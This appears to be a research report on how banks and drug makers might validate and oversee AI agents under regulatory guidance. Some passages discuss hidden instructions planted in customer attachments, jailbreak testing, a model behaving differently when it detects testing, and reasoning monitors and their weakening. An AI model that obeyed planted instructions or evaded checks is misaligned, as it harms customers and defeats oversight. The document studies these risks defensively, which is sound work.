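Canada's financial regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, explicitly includes AI in its definition of a model. Its Guideline E-23, published in September 2025, defines a model as any application of assumptions or statistical techniques, "including AI/ML methods", that processes input data to generate results. "Results" is much wider than the "quantitative estimates" in the US text, and can include a drafted letter or a decision to pay. The guideline applies to both insurers and banks, which have until 1 May 2027 to prepare.

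The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority reached a similar position earlier, without writing a special rule for AI. Under its supervisory statement SS1/23, a model's output may be qualitative as well as quantitative. The authority also asks banks to consider applying the relevant parts of model risk management to complex rule-based methods that affect important decisions, even if they don't count as models. SR 26-2 excludes most such software. However, SS1/23 is narrower in which banks it covers, because it applies only to those with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold.

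Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, reviewed how banks managed the risks of AI models and then, in November 2025, proposed separate guidelines on AI risk. These would cover generative AI and agents at all financial institutions. Institutions would keep an inventory of their AI and judge each use by its impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it.

| | Treatment of agents | Status |
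|---|---|---|
| US banks, SR 26-2 | Outside the guidance; each bank determines the controls | In force since April 2026; non-binding |
| Canada, E-23 | Inside a broad definition of a model | Final; takes effect on 1 May 2027 |
| UK, SS1/23 | No exclusion; the definition is broad enough to include them | In force since May 2024 |
| Singapore, AI risk guidelines | Covered by name in guidelines of their own | Proposed in November 2025; consultation closed in January 2026 |
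| EU drug makers, Annex 22 | No language models in critical applications | Still a draft on 4 November 2026 |

The Canadian and British definitions address the first half of the critics' argument. A bank that follows them will find it hard to justify leaving an agent that pays refunds off its list, and once the agent is listed, auditors can select it for review. The definitions help less with the second half, because a validator still has to decide what to test. Singapore's proposal may help more with that decision because it was written with AI in mind. Institutions would rank uses partly by how much they rely on the AI, so an agent that acts alone would get more attention than one that drafts letters for staff.

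After May 2027, Canadian banks will have a clear duty to treat agents as models, while US banks of similar size will have only their own policies. A test with planted faults could then compare how well the two groups oversee agents. But the banks also differ in their supervisors and in how quickly they adopt AI, so a small difference in results would be weak evidence of the duty's effect.

### Exclusion from guidance is not exemption from law

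The usual reply to the critics is that they read too much into a footnote. The US agencies excluded agents from one non-binding document, and the laws behind it still apply. Stanley says the exclusion "is not a reprieve". Supervisors can still act against unsafe practices, whether or not a model is involved, so a bank whose agent sends money to thieves can't defend itself by citing the definition of a model. Morrison Foerster also notes, in its summary of the OCC's newer framework, that AI does not change a bank's legal obligations.

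Banks can also face private lawsuits. A customer can sue over a refund that an agent wrongly refused, regardless of how the bank classifies the agent. American Banker cites a report by MIT and the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies left significant gaps in coverage. The percentage is so large partly because there were few such cases in 2021.

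The FDA has applied an existing drug regulation to a company's use of AI. In April 2026, Drapeau reports, it sent a manufacturer a warning letter with a separate subsection on inappropriate use of AI. The company had used AI-generated specifications and master production records without adequate review by its quality unit. The FDA didn't need a rule about AI to object, because the existing rule on the quality unit's duties covered the case.

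These replies show that nobody has exempted agents from the law, but the critics mainly worried about whether anyone checks an agent before it does harm. Bank supervisors can punish an unsafe practice even if they never told validators what to test. The FDA, too, objected to the documents only after they were in use.

Supporters of the US approach, including Stanley, also argue that flexible principles may stay useful longer than fixed tests. History gives this argument some support. The principle of effective challenge by independent experts dates from 2011 and applies to agents without rewording. The same text sets a minimum of one review a year, which would be of little use for an agent whose vendor updates it every few months. The European drafters wrote precise technical criteria in July 2025, and within a year they were gathering evidence on whether to relax them.

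Drapeau argues that GMP has long had a way to manage components that behave differently from one day to the next, because it manages people. Drug makers define an operator's duties, test whether the operator can perform them, watch the results and test again when conditions change, without requiring the operator to be deterministic. He would apply the same process to a particular person working with a particular version of an AI system on a defined task. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 takes a similar approach, with seven steps for assessing whether an AI model is credible enough for a specific use. The comparison with people is limited, though, because a faulty agent may make the same mistake at every factory where the company has installed it, rather than spoiling one batch at a time as a careless operator does.

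Bhandari describes a case in which existing compliance procedures did work, although slowly. A European drug maker had an AI tool that proposed a risk rating for each deviation, and the quality team approved the ratings one by one. During a periodic review, Bhandari and the client compared ratings across sites and noticed that one site's deviations were always rated medium or low. Some should have been rated high. The tool had learned from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When the tool didn't find familiar words such as "sterile", it rated the event low, or medium at best.

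The company responded by tightening its change control, the procedure for approving alterations to a validated system. Staff now need a formal change and an assessment before they use the tool at a site whose data it wasn't trained on. The review that exposed the error and the procedure that corrected it were both standard GMP practice. But the error became visible only after several months of results, and by then the quality team had approved every rating. This is also only one case, and a consultant chose to report it.

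How well flexible principles work depends heavily on who fills in the details. A large bank with good engineers can turn "appropriate governance and controls" into limits on the refund agent's payments and an alarm when payments jump. A bank with a small risk team may write only one paragraph, and nothing in SR 26-2 would help it see that this is inadequate.

### The attorneys general

On 24 September 2026 the attorneys general of 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa asked congressional leaders to regulate the AI industry. They wrote in their letter that "the stakes have never been higher" for preventing AI agents from causing grave harms (quoted in Tyson, 2026, *26 state attorneys general call on Congress to rein in AI*). New York's attorney general, Letitia James, referred to recent reports of agents "breaking containment" (ABC News, 2026, *23 states urge Congress to regulate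 AI*).

The group asked for federal oversight of safety testing and a measured pace of AI development. It also wanted Congress to preserve the states' power to regulate AI (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026). Pape contrasted these demands with the banking agencies' decision to leave agents out of their guidance (*AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, 2026).

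The contrast is real but inexact, because the demands mostly concern the companies that develop AI. A federal testing regime could make the language model inside the refund agent safer, but the bank would still have to decide whether the agent belongs in its inventory, how much it may refund without approval, and who can shut it off.

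## The view that compliance work can take the place of control

Both views so far assume that a bank's compliance staff would control the refund agent if they had suitable rules and tests. Some sociologists and accounting scholars give reasons to doubt this. They argue that organizations often adopt policies, committees and reviews because outsiders expect them, whether or not these change what the organization can detect or prevent. When they don't, the result is usually called compliance theater. The theory is decades older than AI agents, and its evidence comes from schools, hospitals, auditors and employers.

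### Structure for the sake of legitimacy

Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that many formal structures, such as departments, job titles and written procedures, reflect rules that the surrounding society regards as rational and proper. The standard explanation at the time was that complicated work needs coordination. They called these rules myths because people take their value for granted, though the rules are not necessarily false. An organization that adopts them gains legitimacy and resources and is more likely to survive, whether or not they improve its work.

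Rules adopted for legitimacy may conflict with what the work requires. According to *Institutionalized Organizations*, organizations respond by loosening internal coordination and control. They let daily activity diverge from the formal structure, which sociologists call decoupling. They also avoid inspecting results too closely, since that might expose this divergence. Meyer and Rowan's examples included hospitals, which count treatments more readily than cures. *Institutionalized Rules and Formal Structures*, from the podcast Talking About Organizations, lists three lines of research that the article started, including one on how far organizational control leads to "more ritualistic conformity".

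Meyer and Rowan thought that organizations find it harder to rely on appearances when customers can judge what they produce. Oversight of agents is unusually exposed to this problem because a board can see that a policy exists but can't see the bad payments that oversight prevented.

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, made a related argument about inspection in *The Audit Society* (1997), which describes how auditing in Britain had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and environmental management. Auditors can rarely watch the work itself, so they mostly examine the organization's system for controlling it. They might ask whether a hospital has a procedure for reviewing errors and whether staff signed the forms. This gives the hospital a reason to produce things an auditor can check. Power argued that an organization can make itself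 auditable in this way without becoming any safer.

Power thought auditing could go wrong in two ways. An organization may set up a unit to deal with the auditors and leave everyone else alone, so the audit changes little. Or the audit may "colonize" the work, so that doctors and teachers start doing whatever scores well. He also noticed that a failed audit usually leads to calls for more auditing, and seldom to doubts about whether auditing works.

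Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law at Berkeley, explained why regulators may not correct the problem. Her main case was US employment discrimination law, which in the 1960s banned discrimination without spelling out what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded with anti-discrimination policies, equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures, which personnel professionals promoted as the way to comply. In *Working Law* (2016), she argued that employers had in effect helped to write the standard by which courts judged them, because over the following decades judges increasingly treated the existence of these structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked.

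US banks and their AI agents are at the first stage of that sequence. SR 26-2 leaves each bank to choose its own controls for agents. If most large banks settle on an AI committee, a written policy and an annual attestation from each agent's owner, consultants will sell that package to smaller banks, and an examiner who has seen it at thirty banks may come to regard it as adequate. A bank that skipped the attestation and spent the money on planted-fault tests might then have to explain why its controls differed from those of other banks. This prediction is based on employment law and may not hold for banks, because examiners, unlike judges, can enter the bank and ask to see the agent running.

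### Two kinds of decoupling

Most research after 1977 looked for gaps between policy and practice. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell argued that this research missed a second kind of gap, between a practice and the goal it is meant to serve.

In an invented example of the first kind, a hospital doesn't carry out its policy that a nurse must check every follow-up appointment its agent books. The ward is short of staff, so nobody checks, and a clerk ticks all the boxes at the end of the month.

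In an example of the second kind, also invented, the nurses check every booking. They honestly record on a form whether the patient, clinic and date match the discharge note. But the agent's typical mistake is to stop reading after the first instruction. When a note lists a blood test in one week and a cardiology visit in six weeks, the agent books only the blood test. The nurses see a correct booking and approve it. They complete 100% of the checks and catch none of the missing cardiology visits, because the form covers only the appointments the agent made.

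An auditor can find the first gap by comparing the policy with what people do. In the second hospital, the same comparison would reveal nothing, because practice matches policy. The auditor would have to take 200 discharge notes, list the appointments each one calls for and count how many are missing from the calendar. Few audit plans include this check, and it requires someone who can read a discharge note.

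Nobody in the second hospital has acted in bad faith. The person who designed the form was probably thinking of mistakes that human clerks make, such as typing the wrong date. Even the first kind of gap can arise without a plan to deceive. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) examines 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Firms facing identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Some managers did so deliberately, which was more likely when outsiders knew much less than the firm did. Others drifted into it while trying to satisfy stakeholders with conflicting demands.

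Bromley and Powell also thought that the second kind was becoming more common, because outsiders increasingly demand transparency and proof that organizations follow their own policies. That pressure narrows the gap between policy and practice. It does much less about the gap between practice and goal, and may widen it, since a manager with a limited budget will spend it on work whose results outsiders can verify. If they are right, the most closely inspected organizations, such as regulated banks, should have few policies that exist only on paper and many routines that staff follow in good faith but that may do little to achieve their goals.

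### How compliance could make oversight worse

A control can be useless without being harmful. If the nurses' form catches nothing, the hospital has lost only some nursing time. Compliance replaces control only if the paperwork leads the organization to do less real checking, or take more risk, than it would have without it. This could happen in at least four ways, and the cases below are invented to show the steps.

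A report to the board can give false assurance. The refund agent starts with a limit of $50. After six months, the board's risk committee sees a slide on which all 30 of the bank's agents have a green mark for "validated", and it approves a limit of $1,000. The refund agent got its mark because its decisions matched past staff decisions, and nobody tested it against hidden instructions. Without the slide, the directors might have asked what harm the agent could do, or left the limit alone. The slide led the bank to take a risk it would otherwise have avoided, since one successful manipulation can now cost twenty times as much.

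Compliance documents can also take up the time experts need for testing. Suppose a bank has two engineers who understand agents well enough to break them, with about 1,040 working hours between them each quarter. If each agent requires 60 hours of templates, attestations and committee papers per quarter, ten agents take 600 hours and leave 440 for testing, while seventeen take 1,020 and leave only 20. The engineers would cut testing rather than paperwork because the documents have a deadline and someone responsible for chasing them. The bank's compliance record would look the same in both cases, since the engineers filed everything on time.

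Developers may redesign or rename a system to avoid review. Suppose a bank requires a four-month full review of any agent that can pay customers. The payments team splits its agent in two. One half reads complaints and writes a recommendation, so the team registers it as a drafting assistant. The other half is a fixed script, which isn't a model under SR 26-2, and it pays whatever the first half recommends. Neither half gets the full review, though together they do what the original agent did. The bank is worse off than if it had no review rule, because its inventory now lists a payment system as two harmless tools. Engineers also split systems for good reasons, so a reviewer can't infer evasion from the design, but reviewing the whole chain from complaint to payment makes that inference unnecessary.

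Finally, slow approval can push people towards tools that nobody has approved. Suppose a dispute handler with 90 open cases hears that the official agent won't arrive until the autumn, so she connects a consumer AI agent to her work email and lets it draft and send replies. The compliance office's list of approved agents is still accurate, but it covers less and less of what staff use. A quicker review with fewer questions might have kept her using an approved agent, whose activity someone could at least see.

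These steps are plausible, but each depends on conditions that vary between organizations. False assurance occurs only if directors trust the slide. The loss of testing time depends on the number of experts being fixed, so a bank can avoid it by hiring a third engineer to handle the paperwork. Studies of past audit duties and of companies' AI use could measure how often these steps occur. A large bank has already experienced something close to false assurance with a statistical model, and the case is very well documented.

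### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, made the trades. Other traders nicknamed one of the office's London traders "the London Whale" because his positions were so large. The main accounts are a January 2013 report by a management task force at the bank and *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, which a US Senate subcommittee published that March.

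The office had to keep its value at risk (VaR) below a limit. VaR estimates how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. At the 95% level JPMorgan used, a VaR of $100 million means losses should exceed that amount on about one trading day in twenty. In January 2012 the office's trades pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit of $125 million for several days. Senior executives, including chief executive Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase to $140 million. Meanwhile the office was finishing a new VaR model, which its staff expected to produce much lower figures.

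The bank's Model Review Group, which was independent of the traders, approved the new model at the end of January, nearly ten months after SR 11-7 took effect. According to the Senate report, the office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million almost overnight. The portfolio had not become safer, and over the first quarter the traders roughly tripled it, from $51 billion to $157 billion in net face value.

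*The Importance of Excel* (Kwak, 2013) quotes the task force's description of the model as a series of spreadsheets that someone had to complete by hand, copying and pasting data from one to the next. The reviewers saw this, and also saw that the model gave some rarely traded contracts the same price from day to day, which made them look less volatile than they were. They said that the office should automate the process and correct the pricing, but approved the model anyway. After the losses, the same group looked again and found that nobody had automated the process.

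The second look also revealed a mistake in a formula. To measure how far a rate had moved, the spreadsheet was supposed to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum, which is twice as large. For a rise from 100 to 110, this gives a movement of 4.8% instead of 9.5%. The task force thought the mistake had probably halved the measured volatility and so lowered the VaR, but it could not determine by how much, or when the mistake had entered the spreadsheet. The formula may therefore have been correct when the reviewers approved the model.

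In January, the reviewers could have done a simpler check by running the new model and the old one, which was still available, on the same portfolio and asking why one result was half the other. The task force found that they had considered this unnecessary because they thought the new model was more sophisticated and should be more accurate. They also accepted a limited comparison of the new model's predictions with actual losses. The task force found some evidence that pressure from the investment office had hurried the review.

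Kwak points out that the direction of the mistake mattered. If the formula had doubled the VaR, the traders would have had to cut their positions, and the bank's quantitative analysts would have examined the model to find out why. A mistake that lets traders take bigger positions gives nobody in the business a reason to complain. SR 11-7 warned of almost exactly this, so JPMorgan's staff had both the relevant guidance and an independent group to act on it.

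Both kinds of decoupling appear in the case. Nobody carried out the required automation. Qualified people did conduct the review and recorded real defects, but it still failed at its purpose of finding out whether the number was right.

The approval also did harm that might not have occurred without a review. Under the old model, the office would have had to reduce its trades or ask senior executives again for a higher limit, and a second request might have led someone to question what the traders were doing. The approved model made that request unnecessary. In April the bank reported that the office's average VaR for the first quarter was $67 million. In May it went back to the old model and corrected the figure to $129 million.

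But the model was only part of the failure. Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and warning levels between January and April 2012, many of them on measures unrelated to the new spreadsheet. Staff noticed the breaches but either raised the limits or let the breaches continue, so they might also have ignored a warning from a flawless VaR model. In its interim findings, *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), JPMorgan Chase blamed poor "judgment, execution and escalation" and said that scrutiny had not kept up with the portfolio.

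The task force's account comes from the bank, and Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, called it an inside job. He noted that its views on Dimon's responsibility matched Dimon's own conclusions. JPMorgan Chase acknowledged in its *Form 8-K* (2013) that regulators might see the facts differently. These are good reasons to distrust the report on who was to blame at the top, but weaker reasons to doubt the spreadsheet errors, which embarrassed the bank and which it had little motive to invent.

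A bank could easily repeat the central mistake with an agent. Suppose its refund agent must stop if more than 2% of its payments are wrong, and the measured rate reaches 2.4%. The payments team proposes a measure it calls more accurate, which no longer counts payments the bank later recovers. The rate falls to 1.2%, reviewers approve the new measure, and the agent continues. Running both measures side by side for a month would show that the agent had not improved.

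### What ceremony can turn into

Defenders of compliance work can accept nearly all of this and still think that a bank should build the compliance apparatus. Their best argument is that a policy adopted for show can later have a real effect, because it creates a job that someone may take seriously. Edelman made this point herself in a 1992 article on employment law. She wrote that equal opportunity offices might begin as symbols but could then strengthen groups inside the company that pressed for the law's goals. Similarly, an "AI risk officer" whom a bank appoints to please examiners may turn out to be persistent and use the right to attend meetings to press for real oversight.

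The sociologist Tim Hallett documented something like this at an American elementary school in *The Myth Incarnate* (2010). The school had formally accepted accountability standards, but its teachers ran their classrooms much as they liked. When a new principal began to enforce the standards, they shaped daily work for the first time, which deeply upset the teachers and caused turmoil. Enforcement can thus give effect to a rule that had been ignored, but it does not guarantee that the rule is a good one. If an administrator at the hospital strictly enforced the nurses' appointment form, the agent would still leave out the cardiology visits.

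JPMorgan's response partly supports the defenders, because the board had an existing structure to strengthen. According to JPMorgan Chase, the board's review committee recommended more systematic reporting to directors on significant model risk and model approval. It also wanted management to understand what the board expected of the "capabilities, stature, and independence" of risk staff, and internal auditors to include the risk function more systematically in their audits. A sceptic would reply, with Power, that a failure of checking had again produced more checking. The recommendation on stature is harder to dismiss in this way, because a reviewer with more standing might have refused to approve the model until someone had automated it.

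The defenders also argue that having no records is no better. Kwak complains that spreadsheets have no audit trail and no way to trace where the data came from, so someone can overwrite a number without anyone knowing. By that account, JPMorgan had too little compliance infrastructure where the calculation took place, however much it had around the approval. Because the reviewers had written down their objections in January, investigators could later establish what they had known.

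Suppose two banks each run 80 agents and learn that thieves have stolen an agent's credentials. The first bank has a neglected inventory that lists only 60 of its agents, and the second has no inventory. The first can start checking those 60 within minutes, while the second must find its agents before it can check them. The neglected inventory is worth having unless the first bank's staff believe it is complete. If they do, they will check 60 agents and tell the board that the problem is over, while the second bank's staff will still be searching and may find all 80 of theirs.

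What staff believe about a record therefore matters as much as the record itself, and a bank can influence those beliefs through the way it writes approvals. JPMorgan's reviewers asked for automation but let the model run without it. A bank could instead approve the refund agent only until 1 March, require engineers to add a daily cap on payments by then, and set the agent's credentials to expire that day. If the cap is missing, the agent stops, and the reviewers don't have to persuade the payments department again.

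## Can model validation be carried over to an agent?

The reviewers who approved JPMorgan's VaR model could have run it beside the old one and compared the results, but the refund agent produces no single number for a validator to compare. Banks have assumed for more than two decades that a model given the same inputs will produce the same output, according to *Rethinking model validation for GenAI governance*, an article by a US model risk leader on the trade site Risk.net. An agent breaks that assumption, but some parts of validation depend on it much less than others.

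| Job | What goes in | What comes out for a scorecard | What happens with an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory entry | The owner's description of purpose, inputs and outputs | An entry that stays accurate until someone changes the model | Needs altering, because tools, instructions and links to other agents can change between reviews |
| Conceptual soundness | Training data, choice of variables, formula | Reasons to expect the score to work for the bank's applicants | Fails for a rented language model; carries over to the design around it |
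| Outcomes analysis | Predictions and later repayment records | Expected defaults set against actual ones | Needs altering, because people must judge whole tasks and rare errors take thousands of trials |
| Ongoing monitoring | Data on applicants, scores and overrides | A warning that the scorecard is going out of date | Carries over, at a much faster pace |
| Change control | A proposed new version | Approval or refusal before release | Carries over to the bank's own changes; fails for a vendor's unannounced ones |
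| Vendor review | The vendor's documents and test results | A judgement on whether the product suits the bank | Needs altering, because general test results say little about the bank's own task |

### Entering the agent in the inventory

A bank first has to decide whether a system belongs in its model inventory. *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, a 2026 Risk.net editorial, reports that most banks gave employees Microsoft's Copilot assistant without validating it because they had classified it as a productivity tool. Bank of America and Goldman Sachs validated such assistants by default. SR 11-7 applied to all of them at the time, so the difference came from how each bank interpreted the word "model". Assistants are also hard to describe in an inventory entry because their purposes depend on what users think to do with them. *The do-it-all machine* (Xiao, 2026) reported on banks'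 race to understand the risks of these multi-purpose bots.

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) explains that even a careful entry can quickly become outdated. A scorecard's owner knows its inputs and outputs when it is registered, but an agent's inputs include documents it looks up and messages from other agents. An employee can change the agent's purpose by editing its instructions, and the vendor can make its validation outdated by updating the language model.

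Narayanan and Nagaraj propose that software write each agent's inventory entry. It would scan the agent's configuration files for the language model version, the list of tools, a digital fingerprint of the instructions and the other agents it relies on. An agent without a valid entry could not run. If an agent failed validation, the software would use the inventory to block every agent that depends on it, directly or through others.

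In a simulation of 17 agents, one agent's failure blocked exactly the six agents that depended on it and left the other ten running. The paper proves that this result follows from the blocking rule, so the simulation mainly confirms that the code works as designed. A real bank would have a harder time finding the dependencies. If a refund agent saves a spreadsheet to a shared folder and a fraud agent reads it every night, the fraud agent depends on the refund agent, but that dependency may be missing from both agents' configuration files.

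### Judging the design

The validator of a scorecard can read its whole formula. Nobody at the bank can do this with a rented language model. An AI head at a large global bank told Risk.net flatly: "You cannot validate a foundation model." (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others build on.)

Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues at Wells Fargo mostly agree about the model itself in *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (2025). They went through SR 11-7's requirements one at a time to find an equivalent for generative AI. They consider it virtually impossible to test the quality of the training data, so they suggest that validators review the published research on the model's strengths and weaknesses. They also say that explaining the model's behaviour as a whole needs considerable research. A literature review is a weak substitute for reading the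 formula, since it describes how the model performed on other people's tasks.

Other design questions carry over well. Validators can still ask why the developers chose this language model, these instructions and this much randomness in its answers. They can also ask whether something simpler would do, and the answer may matter more than it did for scorecards. Suppose 60% of card disputes are duplicate charges. A fixed rule could match two payments with the same merchant, amount and date. The agent would then handle only the other 40%, which would give validators a smaller, better-defined job to test.

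They can also adapt sensitivity analysis. A validator testing a scorecard raises an applicant's income slightly and sees how far the score moves, whereas one testing a language model changes the wording. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, tried this on a small Google model. They described a borrower who earned €60,000 a year, paid €24,000 towards debts and had missed no payments, and they supplied the classification rules, under which a debt ratio between 30% and 50% meant medium risk. The borrower's ratio is 40%, so the correct answer is medium risk.

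They asked for the classification in five wordings and ran each 100 times at three settings of randomness. How often the model wrongly answered "high" depended strongly on the wording. Telling it to review the ratio first didn't solve the problem, and some attempts to clarify the question made the answers worse.

One wording of the prompt asked for the classification first and an explanation underneath. Some responses began with "high risk", worked through the arithmetic and then corrected the classification to medium. Those responses are wrong if a validator scores only the first line, but correct if the validator scores the whole response. For an agent, the right scoring method depends on the software around the model, because a payment system that reads the first line will have acted before the correction comes.

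The test used one small model and one invented borrower, and the strongest current models would probably get the arithmetic right. The method is more useful than the error rates. It requires only the model's responses, so a bank can use it even when the vendor keeps the model's inner workings secret.

### Three thousand clean trials

Outcomes analysis has to change more because the refund agent makes no forecasts. People have to decide what a correct outcome is, run the agent on test disputes and judge what it did.

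Validators should also weigh errors by cost, as Garcia-Lorite and Merino suggest, by multiplying the probability of each outcome by its cost and adding up the results. Suppose the refund agent handles 97% of disputes correctly, wrongly refuses a $20 refund in 2.9% and wrongly pays $5,000 in 0.1%. The expected loss per dispute is 0.029 × $20 + 0.001 × $5,000, or $5.58. The wrongful $5,000 payments account for about 90% of that loss, so they are the most important error to measure, even though validators will see only about one in every 1,000 disputes.

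Suppose the bank wants to show, with 95% confidence, that the agent makes a serious error in fewer than 1 in 1,000 disputes. It would need about 3,000 independent trials with no serious errors. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* trials would be 0.999ⁿ, which drops below 5% at 2,995 trials. Statisticians estimate this number by dividing 3 by the error rate, a shortcut called the rule of three.

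To support the claim that an agent makes serious errors in fewer than one in 1,000 disputes, the bank needs 3,000 trials without a serious error. If the agent makes one, the bank needs about 4,700 trials to support the same claim. At ten minutes per dispute, reviewing 3,000 trials takes 500 hours. An agent that passes this test could still make almost five serious errors a day if it handles 5,000 disputes daily.

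The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Validators short of test material might run each of 300 past disputes ten times, for a total of 3,000 trials. But if the agent either always or never mishandles a particular dispute, the repeats add no information, and the validators have only 300 independent trials, which support a limit of 1 in 100.

Language models do behave somewhat like this. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, six times each. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its errors had fallen at random across tries and questions, it would have answered a given question correctly four times in a row about 91.5% of the time (0.978⁴). The actual figure was 97.5%. The model usually got a question right every time or wrong every time,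 so the repeats added little information about its overall error rate.

Answering consistently across different versions of a question was much harder for the models. Kelly and colleagues wrote the questions in groups of four close variants and counted a group as solved only if the model answered each variant correctly on all four tries, 16 in all. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries but solved only 85.8% of the groups on average. Small gaps between models also widened, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 trailing GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and 29.4 points on whole groups. A bank that picks a model by its single-try accuracy may therefore overlook a difference in consistency that its customers will notice.

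These percentages don't predict how the refund agent would do. The models answered single questions without tools, and nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images. The researchers also kept only questions that at least one model had failed, which makes failures more common than in ordinary work.

Garcia-Lorite and Merino point out that a customer who uses a closed model over the internet can't verify it, which is a further problem with independence. They also show that a small sample can easily miss unusual behaviour. In another experiment, they told the model that the user disliked a certain album and asked it to name the best album ever. It named seven different albums in 50 runs and eleven in 300.

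### Cases that the sample leaves out

The trials must also resemble the work the agent will do, and the statistics are least reliable when they don't. Suppose that 1 in 2,000 past disputes came with an attachment containing hidden instructions to an AI, and that the agent obeys every one. A random sample of 3,000 disputes has a 22% chance of containing none of these attachments. The agent's true error rate is 1 in 2,000, so the bank's claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000 is correct, but it would become false if thieves learned that the trick works and sent 500 such attachments in a day.

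Validators have to look for attacks deliberately, as security testers do. Bhattacharyya and colleagues call for extensive testing against "jailbreaks", which are messages written to get a model past its safety restrictions. Narayanan and Nagaraj would require tests with planted instructions before an agent in their highest risk tier could run. But these tests don't produce a confidence level. If testers try 40 techniques and none succeeds, they still can't calculate the chance that a forty-first would. And if a model detects that it is being tested, it may behave differently, which would make the results a poorer guide to its behaviour in use.

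Banks will want software to do some of the judging so that they can run enough trials. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe several ways to detect invented facts. A second model can check whether each statement in an output contradicts the source document, or the validator can ask the model the same question several times and treat disagreement between the answers as a warning. Bhattacharyya and colleagues would still have people review a sample to measure how often the automatic judge is wrong.

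If the judge overlooks one serious error in five, the bank needs 3,750 clean results instead of 3,000. Checking for disagreement between repeated answers misses an error when the model gives the same wrong answer each time. Kelly and colleagues traced about half of the shortfall in consistency to questions that a model got wrong on all six tries.

*Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* reports no test results for its framework and mainly covers summaries, document search and first drafts. One of its controls requires that a qualified person always review the output and that the output never feed into an automated workflow. The refund agent, however, is meant to feed its output into the payment system. A bank could follow the whole framework and learn a good deal about how well the agent writes without learning whether it can safely issue refunds.

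### Tasks with many steps

A complicated dispute might take the agent 20 steps, from reading the complaint to recording the payment. If each step succeeds 99.5% of the time and errors are independent, the agent completes the whole task about 90% of the time (0.995^20). At 50 steps, that falls to 78%. To complete 99% of 20-step tasks, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.95% of the time.

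Real errors aren't independent, which can raise or lower the success rate. An agent may notice that a search returned nothing and try again. If it repairs half its mistakes before they affect the outcome, it completes about 95% of the 20-step tasks successfully.

Errors may also be concentrated in a few difficult cases. Suppose 5% of complaints arrive as photographed letters, on which the agent gets each step right only 90% of the time, and it never fails on the rest. Its average reliability per step is still 99.5%. About 96% of all tasks succeed, which looks better than 90%, but customers who send photographed letters get a correct result only about 12% of the time. If most of those customers are elderly, the bank has a problem that neither average shows. Bhattacharyya and colleagues sensibly propose sorting the test cases into groups with similar meaning or language and looking for groups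 with unusually poor results.

An early mistake can also ruin the rest of the task. If the agent copies the wrong account number in step 3 and does every later step correctly, a validator who scores each step separately will pass 19 out of 20, even though the money goes to the wrong account. Validators therefore have to test whole tasks, in a copy of the bank's systems where the agent's actions have no real consequences. Banks have such test environments for their payment software, but a model risk group used to validating scorecards may never have needed one.

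### Monitoring after launch

Monitoring carries over more easily, and an agent's errors can be detected sooner than a credit model's. A bank may wait a year or more to find out whether a borrower defaults, whereas a customer may complain within days if an agent fails to issue a refund.

However, banks lose the warning that frequent overrides give. Nobody overrides an agent that pays refunds on its own, so the bank needs another way to detect errors, for example by having staff review 50 randomly chosen refunds every day. If 2% of refunds are wrong, the reviewers have a 64% chance of seeing a wrong one on the first day. If only 0.1% are wrong, the chance is about 5% a day, and they will wait almost three weeks on average to see one.

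A bank can also watch for changes in the mix of an agent's actions. Suppose the refund agent normally pays 60% of claims, refuses 30% and asks for more information on 10%. One week it pays 75%, refuses 15% and still asks for more information on 10%. The total variation distance between the two mixes, which is half the sum of the absolute changes, is 0.15. The bank could set an alarm at 0.10, and somebody should then check whether the new mix is worse, because the alarm only detects that it changed.

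*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), by researchers at Santander's AI research lab, tested a similar alarm in a simulation. They compared it with an alarm that counted only prohibited actions, and set both to give false alarms in no more than 5% of normal runs. The alarm for changes in the mix of actions sounded a median of 65 time steps before the violation, against 12 for the other. But the researchers had built the simulation so that the mix of harmless actions always changed before prohibited actions increased, and they make no claim beyond that case. If a thief persuades the refund agent to send the usual number of refunds to the wrong accounts, the mix stays the same and the alarm doesn't sound.

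Narayanan and Nagaraj would also monitor the agent's written reasoning, since an agent can keep producing the same outputs for different and worse reasons. They would record at least 500 sample runs before launch, then measure how far later reasoning moves away from those. In their simulation, a common way of setting the alarm threshold wrongly flagged about 90% of the normally behaving agents in the highest risk tier, because its sample sizes didn't match those used in operation. A bank's staff would soon learn to ignore an alarm that was wrong so often. Once the sample sizes matched, the normal agents stayed within bounds and the monitor flagged every agent whose reasoning had drifted.

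A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning also depends on that reasoning being informative. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) draws on the UK AI Security Institute's tests of new models before release. It finds that many of the properties that let monitors catch an agent's bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

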